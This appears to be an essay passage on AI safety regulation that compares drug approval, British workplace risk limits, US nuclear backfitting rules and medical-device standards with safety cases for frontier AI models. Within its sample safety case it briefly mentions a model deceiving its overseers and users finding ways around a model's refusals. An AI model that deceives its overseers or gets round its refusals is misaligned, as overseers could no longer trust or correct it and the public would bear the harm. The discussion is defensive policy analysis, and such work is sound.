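The FDA approved rofecoxib in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, those on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems than those on naproxen, an older painkiller, but more heart attacks. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not settle this because it had no placebo group. In a later trial of about 2,600 people, those on rofecoxib had roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on placebo. The difference became apparent only after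 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

Throughout those five years, anyone who subtracted rofecoxib's known risks from its benefits overestimated its net benefit, because the known risks left out some heart attacks. The benefit to people's stomachs was real, but nobody could have inferred the missing heart attacks from it.

### Do AI models meet the same conditions?

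General-purpose AI models meet some of the conditions that make benefit-risk assessment workable for drugs.

General-purpose AI models do not have a defined use. The FDA judged natalizumab for one disease at a time, letting it return for multiple sclerosis in 2006 and approving it for Crohn's disease in 2008, so benefits to one group of patients did not have to make up for harms to the other. A developer releases a general-purpose model for drafting letters, writing software and discussing symptoms all at once. Anyone who totals the good and the harm across these uses lets time saved on letters offset bad medical advice. Some narrower products do have a defined use, including the ambulance system and many products that companies build on general models.

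Controlled trials can measure the benefit of one use at a time. The city could run a trial of the ambulance system, and a hospital could run one of an AI that reads scans. But no trial can measure a general-purpose model's effect on society as a whole, because there is no second society to compare with. Claims about that total effect are forecasts, which the FDA would not accept as substantial evidence. Developers also change their models often, so a trial's results may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

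In drug treatment, the person who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* describes the adverse effects of drugs like natalizumab as something patients must accept in order to benefit. A natalizumab patient also hears about PML before the first infusion and can refuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice is in a similar position if she knows how often it is wrong, but someone who loses his savings to a fraudster using the same chatbot gains nothing from the fraudster's subscription, and nobody asked him to accept the risk. Research ethics restricts using benefits to some people to justify risks to others, but the FDA's framework mostly avoids this problem because it typically deals with patients deciding about their own treatment.

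Drug regulators sometimes also consider risks to people who don't take the drug. For vaccines and other drugs against infectious disease, the FDA considers the risk of passing the disease on. For opioid painkillers, it counts misuse and overdose among people who were never prescribed them. Opioids are therefore a better comparison than natalizumab for a model that can help criminals, but the amount of a drug in circulation still limits the damage. When Biogen stopped selling natalizumab, the drug could have caused PML only in the people who had taken it, a few thousand in trials and about 7,000 outside them. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, the victims could include people who had never used the model.

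AI developers can do only some of the monitoring that is possible for drugs. With TOUCH, the FDA can count both infections and patients, so it can calculate a rate. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count conversations even more easily than Biogen counts infusions, but it seldom learns whether a user followed the advice and came to harm. Many harms from AI would also be hard to attribute, as rofecoxib's heart attacks were, because fraud and wrong diagnoses were common before chatbots existed. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't reliably count either uses or injuries.

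The power to withdraw a model also depends on how it was released. A company can switch off a model on its own servers at least as fast as Biogen stopped its sales, but it cannot recall copies people have downloaded. Withdrawal can also cause harm. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* notes that when patients stop the drug, the disease may return to its earlier level of activity within four to seven months. A city that had let its experienced dispatchers go would have a similar problem if it switched off the ambulance system.

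So a model on its developer's servers meets the withdrawal condition and part of the monitoring condition, while a downloadable model meets neither. Both kinds can have controlled evidence for particular uses. But neither kind has a defined use, and both can harm people who didn't choose to use them. These two gaps matter most for calling a model safe in the FDA's sense. Without a defined use, it is unclear which benefits to count, and when harm spreads to other people, the people who bear the risk are no longer the same people who benefit.

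### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Several writers have proposed drug-style approval for AI. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed that a federal agency approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. A developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures were in place against harmful misuse. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked a US Senate subcommittee for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely.

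These proposals mainly borrow the FDA's approval process, in which the developer has to produce evidence and an agency that does not profit from the product decides. People who defend an AI model by its net benefit usually adopt the FDA's definition of "safe" without this process. That is bad for the public, because the process is largely what makes the definition tolerable. Biogen, for example, had to submit a summary arguing that natalizumab's benefits exceeded its risks, but the FDA decided whether to approve the drug.

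Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that if governments applied approval regulation simplistically, it would fit the most advanced models badly, because the product is hard to define, several companies may help build and adapt it, and the harms are deeply uncertain and may spread from one place to another. They remain open to the idea, and think that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

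Their objections seem to me stronger against copying the FDA's weighing than against copying its gate.

An agency could refuse to license a model until its developer had described the failure modes and estimated their likelihood, no matter how large the promised benefits were. It would still have to decide what counts as a new model, but it would not have to add up the model's effects on everyone.

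Approval also takes time, and people who would benefit from a product lose out while they wait. The FDA accepted one year of data on natalizumab instead of two because many patients kept relapsing on the existing drugs. Both multiple sclerosis patients with PML had taken natalizumab for more than two years, so the agency would probably have learned of the infection before sales began if it had waited for the full results. An AI developer who asks for the same leniency should be able to say whom the existing options are failing and what those people would lose by waiting another year.

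## Risk limits that benefits cannot override

The FDA can approve a very dangerous drug if the disease it treats is worse. British safety inspectors and American nuclear regulators instead first ask whether a risk exceeds a limit. If it does, the company generally cannot justify it by pointing to benefits. Makers of medical devices also start from a limit, but large enough benefits can sometimes justify a device that exceeds it.

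### Britain's three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates the risks that work creates for employees and the public in Great Britain. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the agency decides which risks to allow. It divides them into three regions, and for risks of death it suggests numerical boundaries:

| Region | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
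|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator makes the activity safer or stops it, whatever its benefits |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator keeps reducing the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they gain |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available |

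In HSE's sense, people tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for certain benefits, such as jobs or electricity, and trust that somebody is controlling it properly. Benefits therefore matter when a risk is in the middle region, but normally make no difference when it is in the top region.

HSE considered relying only on comparing the costs and benefits of safety measures. One of its objections was that this would put no upper bound on risk. HSE instead bases its upper limits on equity, its name for the principle that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

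Suppose the ambulance system's errors kill six people a year in a city of 600,000. The average resident's risk is 1 in 100,000, well within the public limit. But suppose three of the six deaths occur among 3,000 residents whose speech is slurred from an earlier stroke. Their risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Someone who looked only at net benefit would weigh the six deaths against the forty lives saved and approve the system. Under HSE's limits, the city would have to make the system safer for those 3,000 people before approving it.

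HSE looks for such groups by assessing the risk to several "hypothetical persons", each representing a different kind of exposure. This also stops an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by regularly replacing the workers so that nobody does it for long.

HSE proposes a separate limit for disasters. It would treat the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

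HSE describes its figures as guidelines, and it may let an activity in the unacceptable region continue for exceptional reasons. It gives the example of emergency crews, who may run such risks briefly while saving lives. In that case the benefit overrides the limit, but the exception would be hard to apply to a product that a company means to sell for years.

The limits also "rarely bite", as HSE admits. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,400 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE had based the limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. Outright bans are rare, but one covers 2-naphthylamine, a cancer-causing chemical that is very difficult to keep away from workers.

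So the rule for the middle region decides most cases. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on that rule, but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator whose risk falls in the tolerable region must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may refuse a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

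Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 5 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new safety system would cut this to 2 in 100,000 for 20 years. The number of deaths it would prevent is:

1,000 people × 20 years × 3/100,000 per year = 0.6

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the safety system is worth £1.2 million. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator could refuse to pay more than that. But if a cost becomes grossly disproportionate only at three times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £3.6 million for it.

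The £2 million and the factor of three are illustrative. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, or twice that for a death from cancer, and did not set a fixed factor. HSE also discounts future benefits, which at its 2001 rates would reduce the £1.2 million to about £1 million. In most cases it skips the calculation and expects operators to follow established good practice.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that critics find ALARP vague and say it causes harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because the operator in the example could stop spending at £2.4 million with a factor of two but would have to spend up to £12 million with a factor of ten.

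The £1.2 million is the benefit of the safety system, not the net benefit of the plant. The value of what the plant produces does not appear in the sum, so the operator would have to buy the system even if the plant made a life-saving medicine. HSE also ignores whether the company can afford a measure. The plant's output matters only if the safety system would slow production. HSE counts that loss as part of the system's cost, which gives the operator of a very productive plant a stronger case for refusing the measure.

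After buying the system, the operator has to consider the next measure too, because a risk of 2 in 100,000 is still in the tolerable region.

### A reactor is no safer because people need it

A federal appeals court drew a similar boundary in American nuclear law, in a dispute about old reactors. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The NRC sometimes orders the owner of a licensed plant to add a newer and better safety feature, which is known as backfitting. Under a 1985 rule, the NRC would generally order a backfit only if it made the public substantially safer and was worth its cost.

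The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. It argued that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on a backfit. The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway, because the court found two tiers in the Act:

- **Adequate protection.** The NRC must decide what this requires, and enforce it, without considering cost. An owner who can't afford the necessary safety features can't run the plant.
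- **Protection beyond that level.** The NRC may demand extra safety but does not have to. Here it may consider cost, and may even require that each measure pass a strict cost-benefit test.

The court relied partly on the wording of the Act. The section on adequate protection refers to health and safety but not to cost, although Congress had written cost-benefit analysis into other laws as early as 1936. The second tier follows from the NRC's discretion. If the agency can choose not to require any extra safety, it can also choose to require only the extra safety that is worth the money.

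The court said that "adequate" does not mean free of risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. The NRC had told the court that it would ignore cost when enforcing the standard but consider cost before making it stricter. The court ruled this out too. Otherwise the agency could have kept a standard it knew was too weak just because a better one was expensive.

The D.C. Circuit relied on a 1973 ruling about the Maine Yankee power plant, which dealt with a reactor's benefits rather than the cost of safety. Opponents wanted the NRC's predecessor to weigh the plant's risks against its benefits when judging whether protection was adequate. The agency refused because a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed" and no more dangerous because people could do without it. A shortage of electricity may be a good reason to accept a reactor's risk, but it doesn't make a meltdown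 less likely.

Judge Williams, one of the three, agreed that the rule should be struck down but would not endorse a complete ban on considering cost in the first tier. He imagined a very expensive safety measure that would save a modest number of lives, at a time when other sources of energy were scarce. If owners shut their reactors because they could not pay for it, he wrote, the Act could operate as a "suicide pact", because the energy shortage and economic damage might kill more people than the measure would save.

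This is a serious objection, because the benefit being weighed against the risk is also human life. Williams himself thought the scenario was remote, and noted that Congress could amend the Act if it happened. Congress seems the right body to decide, because it can compare a national energy shortage with the danger from reactors, whereas a company applying for a licence will nearly always say that the country needs its plant.

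The NRC amended its rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the following year. The NRC says this version bars it from considering cost when ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection. The agency is now changing many of its other rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing, and *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the NRC also wants to drop a 50-year-old principle of minimising people's exposure to radiation. Only Congress can remove the requirement of adequate protection, because it is in the Act itself, but the NRC has considerable freedom to decide what adequate protection means.

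### Medical devices and the exposed wire

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, is the international standard for managing the risks of products such as scanners and infusion pumps. It requires each manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify the acceptable level. A manufacturer might require that a fault that could kill a patient be "improbable", but allow one that causes a minor injury to be "occasional".

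van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, sets out the order of the steps. The manufacturer writes its criteria into a plan, identifies the hazards, estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria. If a risk fails, the manufacturer has to reduce it, preferably by changing the design so that the danger cannot arise. If that is impossible, it adds a protective measure such as a cover or an alarm, and if that isn't enough, it gives users warnings and instructions. Then it estimates the risk again.

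The manufacturer may argue that the benefits outweigh the risk only if the risk still fails the criteria for acceptability and reducing it further is not practicable. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

Suppose a machine that treats tumours with radiation reddens patients' skin more often than the manufacturer's criteria allow. Engineers may be able to aim the beam better but find no way to reach a deep tumour without passing through skin. The manufacturer may then present evidence that the treatment is worth the harm. Suppose the machine also has an exposed wire that could electrocute a nurse. Engineers can cover the wire, so the manufacturer is not allowed to justify leaving it exposed by citing the tumours the machine cures.

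Pharma Intelligence's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* quotes draft guidance for the standard, under which benefit-risk analysis should rest on objective evidence and should generally leave out purely theoretical risks and benefits.

Manufacturers must also judge a device's total risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Under the 2007 edition, they first compared the total with their criteria and could consider benefits if it didn't meet them. Since 2019, they have had to judge every device's total risk in relation to its benefits. This can count against a device with little benefit, even if each of its risks is small, but it can also help a manufacturer justify a large total.

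European medical device law considers benefits earlier. According to the consultancy NAMSA's guide *Risk Management for MDR*, manufacturers must reduce every risk, however small, as far as possible and include it in the benefit-risk analysis. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that manufacturers should keep adding safeguards until more would no longer reduce the risk or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, an alarm that went off so often that nurses ignored the machine would worsen that balance.

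### Where benefits enter

| | British workplaces | US nuclear plants | Medical devices under ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | HSE | NRC | The manufacturer |
| Can benefits excuse a risk over the limit? | Only in exceptional cases, such as rescues | No | Yes, if the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce the risk |
| What happens within the limit? | The operator reduces the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | The NRC may order extra safety and may consider its cost | The manufacturer weighs the total remaining risk against the benefits |

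The device standard is the closest of the three to how the FDA judges drugs. Unlike the other two, it lets manufacturers keep a risk that fails their own criteria, but only after they have described the risk, estimated it and tried to reduce it.

### Doesn't every limit already include benefits?

A defender of net benefit can reply that these limits rest on an unstated judgment about benefits. If HSE gave benefits no weight, it would set the limit at zero rather than let anyone face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. HSE based its limit for disasters on the risk that ministers had found just tolerable at industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames, and the ministers presumably knew the plants' benefits. Koessler and colleagues note that when the NRC set safety goals for nuclear power in 1983, it considered the risks of coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

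The objection is right that setting a risk limit involves weighing benefits. A legislature also considers how much time people save by driving fast when it sets a speed limit, but a driver still cannot get out of a ticket by explaining that her meeting was important. The legislature weighed the benefits before it knew who would be driving, and the limit applies to everyone, so police officers only have to measure speed.

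HSE and the NRC likewise set their limits in advance and for all operators. An inspector can check a plant against them without estimating how much good the plant does, and the owner can't get a looser limit by promising more benefits. The judgment about benefits is also easier to criticise when it is expressed as one published number. Anyone who thinks 1 in 10,000 is too high can say so without examining a particular factory's finances.

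This reply works less well for medical devices. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance, but it sets them for its own product, so it can take into account the benefits it hopes to offer. Regulations and international standards constrain the criteria but leave some room for this. AI companies that write their own acceptance criteria, as the EU's Code of Practice has them do, are in much the same position.

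### Numerical limits for frontier AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks of their most advanced AI would be intolerable. They did not have to state these thresholds as amounts of risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies were instead using capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards when a model acquires them. For example, a company might tighten security once a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

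The researchers propose that companies and regulators also define risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm directly. For example, a threshold might prohibit an AI system from raising the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Another example is Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year for events that kill at least 1,000 people.

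Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for such limits. The most important here is that a limit fixed in advance is harder to relax once the risk has been estimated. Stating limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company was strict about one danger and lax about another.

Choosing a limit is difficult because existing ones vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they range across industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, so a regulator can find a precedent for almost any view. How strict a limit is also depends on what it covers. For rocket launches, American regulators once set limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about as strict. An AI company could therefore make a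 limit look demanding by applying it to one narrow type of attack at a time.

Regulators would also have to decide which harms count and over what period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover harm to users and harm by criminals, but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They warn that this distinction will often be unclear. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

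Checking whether a system meets the limit is even harder. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of one is below one in ten million per year. Nuclear engineers can instead base their estimates partly on the known failure rates of components, though HSE cautions that such estimates have large margins of error. AI developers have no comparable failure rates to use, and Koessler and colleagues add that the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood.

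A strict risk limit also changes which estimates a company has reason to distort. A company that wants to release a model can overstate the benefits to pass a net-benefit test, but this doesn't help it meet a strict limit, so it is tempted to understate the risk instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies split each estimate among several people. One assessor might consider only whether a model helps somebody plan a biological attack, while others consider later steps, such as producing and releasing the agent. None of them could easily tell which answer would bring the total under the limit. But the assessors' probabilities are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If five assessors each give half the correct probability, the result is 1/32 of the correct figure.

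Because the estimates are so unreliable, the researchers recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would use its risk limit to set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those, since testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm it will cause.

This is a sensible way to treat the estimates, but it leaves a gap. Koessler and colleagues allow that a company might learn that one of its capability thresholds fails to keep the risk acceptable and still leave it unchanged because the capability brings substantial benefits. That company has gone back to deciding by net benefit just when the limit would have stopped it. HSE's exception for rescues is much narrower.

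The researchers also complain that companies look too much at whether a model *could* cause a disaster and too little at how likely this is, which can make thresholds too strict. HSE accepts that kind of strictness when the likelihood of an event is very uncertain. It then assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. For frontier AI, this would mean preparing for a model to help with a biological attack even though nobody can say how probable that is. This would be expensive, and companies would sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm.

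However, a company can keep benefits out of the first step without having a precise probability. Testers can find out whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon without knowing how many scientists it also helps. If the model does, the company can require safeguards before release, and choose them before anyone has estimated the model's benefits.

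## What a safety case must argue, and where benefits belong in it

A risk limit only protects people if particular systems are shown to meet it. In British nuclear power, offshore oil and several other industries, the company that runs a system has to argue in writing that it does, in a document called a safety case. British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The idea was that a regulator would set the goal and the operator, who knew the plant best, would work out how to meet it. Offshore oil followed after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, and high-rise housing after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people.

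Researchers have been adapting safety cases to AI in earnest since 2024. The method is useful here because a safety case has to show which claim each piece of evidence supports, so readers can easily check what a statement about benefits contributes to the argument.

### From the top claim down to the evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies which system the case covers, who may use it, with what safeguards and for how long. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports the smallest claims. Readers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer has to explain why passing its tests makes the risk acceptable, so a list of the tests it has run is not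 a safety case.

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, a branch for each hazard and the evidence at the bottom. Suppose a company wants to offer a new AI model to anyone who registers. The top claim might be that for the next year the model, available only through the company's servers and with monitoring switched on, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Three claims would support it:

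1. The model is very unlikely to help anyone carry out a biological attack.
   - Before training, developers removed most texts on making such weapons. The evidence is an audit of the data and the model's poor scores on specialist questions.
   - At release, the model refuses dangerous requests. The evidence is that outside testers failed to get useful instructions from it, with an estimate of how often such testers find a weakness when there is one.
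   - After release, staff notice and block new ways around the refusals. The evidence is a series of timed drills.
2. The model is very unlikely to do great damage by deceiving the people who oversee it. The evidence again comes from training, testing and monitoring.
3. All other hazards together add too little risk to break the limit. The evidence is a record of how the company searched for hazards and what outside experts added to its list.

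The company would also state its assumptions, for example, that nobody steals the model and that its own engineers do not retrain it or give it new tools. If an assumption fails, the company has to revise the case.

Reviewers then try to break the argument. They check whether the smaller claims imply the top one, whether the evidence supports them, and whether some of the tests give the same results when someone else runs them. A reviewer of this case should object that "very unlikely" is too vague to add up to less than one in ten million. No developer could support such a small number today, and Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold.

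They also expect early cases to rely on "inability arguments", meaning arguments that a model could not cause a disaster even if it tried. As models improve, developers will instead have to argue that safeguards contain a dangerous model or that it reliably behaves well, claims that are harder to support.

### Where would the benefits attach?

Adding the sentence "the model brings large benefits" to this case would not strengthen any claim about a hazard. It does not support the claim about refusals, because helping doctors write letters does not make the refusals harder to get around. Revenue from the model might pay for more monitoring staff, but then the evidence for the monitoring claim would be the staff and how well they do in drills. No other claim relies on the benefits as an assumption.

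The sentence can go in two places outside the tree. One is the reasoning behind the limit, since whoever set it may have considered what society gains from AI. The other is the decision made after the safety case. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, a developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to decision-makers such as the company's board or a regulator. A board can then consider benefits when it already has a statement of the risk.

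Some benefits reduce a hazard. For example, a model that helped hospitals recognise an outbreak sooner could lower the death toll of a biological attack. The developer should put that specific claim under the biological hazard, with evidence that hospitals use the model this way and respond faster because of it. Buhl and colleagues list such defensive uses among the open questions for safety cases. A general claim that the model has large benefits would still not support any part of the safety case.

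Keeping benefits separate from risk depends on a precise top claim. If the company had claimed only that its model was "acceptably safe", and meant that the good outweighed the harm, then the sentence about benefits would support the top claim directly, and enough benefits could make up for weak refusals. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". This helps, but a developer still has to say what risk is unacceptable before anyone can tell whether the argument relies on benefits.

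Benefits can also influence the scope of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues note that both developers and society gain when it covers more uses, because people can then do more with the system. However, a wider scope brings in more hazards, so the developer has more to prove.

### A wider case with benefits inside it

Habli and colleagues do put benefits in an AI safety case. They argue that safety is one ethical obligation among several, and that developers often have to trade these off against one another. Their top claim is therefore that the use of the system is ethically acceptable, and the engineering argument about hazards comes lower down. The layers treat benefits differently:

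| Part of the case | What the developer argues | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | Yes, against the risks |
| Beneficence | Particular groups of people benefit | Yes, this is the claim |
| Non-maleficence | The system causes no unjustified harm | Possibly, through the word "unjustified" |
| System safety | The developer has controlled each hazard | No |
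| Model safety | The AI model meets the requirements that the hazards impose | No |

One of their examples is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. The two hazards are that emergency services miss a real fire or go to one that does not exist. To control the risk of missed fires, the system must identify 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. To control the risk of false alarms, it must raise no more of them than the current service, which averages 52 a month. None of the requirements concerns how much forest the satellite saves. A system that found only 90% of the fires would not meet them, however valuable those detections were.

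The ethical layers come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). Its worked example is an imaginary robo-taxi service. The developer lists the benefits in one table, with who gets each one, how likely it is and how much it matters to them. A second table lists the remaining risks to each group in the same way, and a third covers limits on people's autonomy. The developer and the people affected consider all three tables together only in the justice argument.

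This is much more demanding than showing a net benefit. The developer needs evidence for the benefits, and the researchers quote Hansson to explain why: "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The service is also unacceptable if any group bears only risk. The convenience of a million passengers would not make robo-taxis acceptable if they endangered pedestrians without benefiting them, or put taxi drivers out of work without compensation.

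Benefits can still enter the argument about harm in one place. Before anyone has compared the tables, Porter and colleagues say that exposing people to a risk may be justifiable because the risk is small, because those people benefit, or because the benefits are "overriding". They don't tell assessors to leave justified harms out of the risk table, but an assessor who did so would count some benefits twice, like the reviewer who wrote "risk: none" for System B. It would be safer to list every remaining harm and decide later which ones are justified.

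Apart from this leak, the two approaches differ less than they seem to. Neither uses a general claim about benefits to support a claim that a hazard is under control. They differ over which document should be called the safety case, and this matters because most people will hear only that a system "passed its safety case". Under Buhl and colleagues' approach, passing means that reviewers accepted an argument about risk, while under the wider approach it means that they accepted a balance of risks, benefits and other values.

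The wider argument still has an advantage, because a narrow safety case might show that the total risk is tiny without showing that it falls entirely on people who gain nothing. A company could get the advantages of both by writing the ethical argument as a separate document that uses the finished safety case as its source for the risks.

### Building safety in, or failing to find danger

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more critical in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They complain that researchers writing safety cases for frontier AI use the term without adopting enough of the practice. Those researchers mostly argue about the moment of release, and say that a model is safe because testers could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument.

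In established safety practice, engineers eliminate or reduce each hazard and record the remaining risk. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, this decision follows the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. In AI, for example, training a model on human feedback may make it less willing to help with weapons but more inclined to flatter its users. The risk owner has to accept the extra flattery explicitly or find another method.

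Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety case, which does not include benefits. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and everything below that claim concerns two hazards: a model that deceives its developers, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Feakins and colleagues are a little hard on Buhl and colleagues, who recommend that developers start the safety case during design and keep updating it after release. But Feakins and colleagues are right that researchers recommend safety cases for AI largely because other industries use them, so the recommendation loses its main support if AI companies leave out what those industries do. That support is not very strong anyway, since Buhl and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners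 think they do.

A safety case that merely confirms what its authors already believed is an example of "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues take from an inquiry into a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had finished a safety case for the aircraft eighteen months earlier. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, which Hugh Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

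Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that one prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his explanation for the poor work. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

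By Kaplan and Garrick's reasoning, thirty years of flying suggests that any failure nobody has thought of is fairly rare, but this inference is reliable only while conditions stay the same. In a 2013 speech, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave listed what had changed. The RAF had been using its Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, the aircraft were getting old and harder to maintain, and the Ministry of Defence kept postponing their retirement. Much of the safety record therefore came from a time when the aircraft were newer and less heavily used.

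The assumption that the Nimrod was safe rested on its record, not its usefulness, so a net-benefit claim did not replace a risk claim. The example still shows the danger of analysing failures after deciding that a system is safe. Someone convinced that an AI model will do enormous good could make the same mistake, treating the list of hazards as a form to complete before a release that everybody already expects.

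Defence Equipment & Support, which buys and maintains equipment for Britain's armed forces, credits the inquiry with the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. The Ministry of Defence's current policy, in *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), is for staff to assess risk by hazard, likelihood and severity, a list that does not include the equipment's usefulness.

### Does arguing for safety make people blind?

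Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the fault lies in the method as well as the people who use it. She criticises the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* and other papers. One of her main objections, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains, is that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. She also objects that developers often write the argument after finishing the system, when it is too late to change much.

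Leveson also argues that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. The consultant Peter Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Even if she were right about the rates, drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case, so comparing industries cannot show that safety cases made things worse.

The objection about bias is harder to answer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and reject the premise that developers write them only at the end, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. AI developers are in an especially weak position to reply. If Feakins and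 colleagues are right that AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release, Leveson's complaint about timing applies to those cases too.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* replies that anyone writing a good case must also work out why the system may be unsafe. This is right, but it relies on biased people to correct their own bias. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", and repeated the idea years later in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017). The new name would at least remind people that their job is to find risks. But people who believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway could have filled in a risk case just as carelessly.

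For AI, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers instead read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point seems to me to count for much against reading the two together. A court hears both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer because it expects each to be biased. Reviewers can likewise expect bias in a safety case, and they would gain little from just renaming it.

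Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues also discuss, would prefer companies to collect evidence about risk without trying to prove safety. Anthropic's risk reports are closer to this idea.

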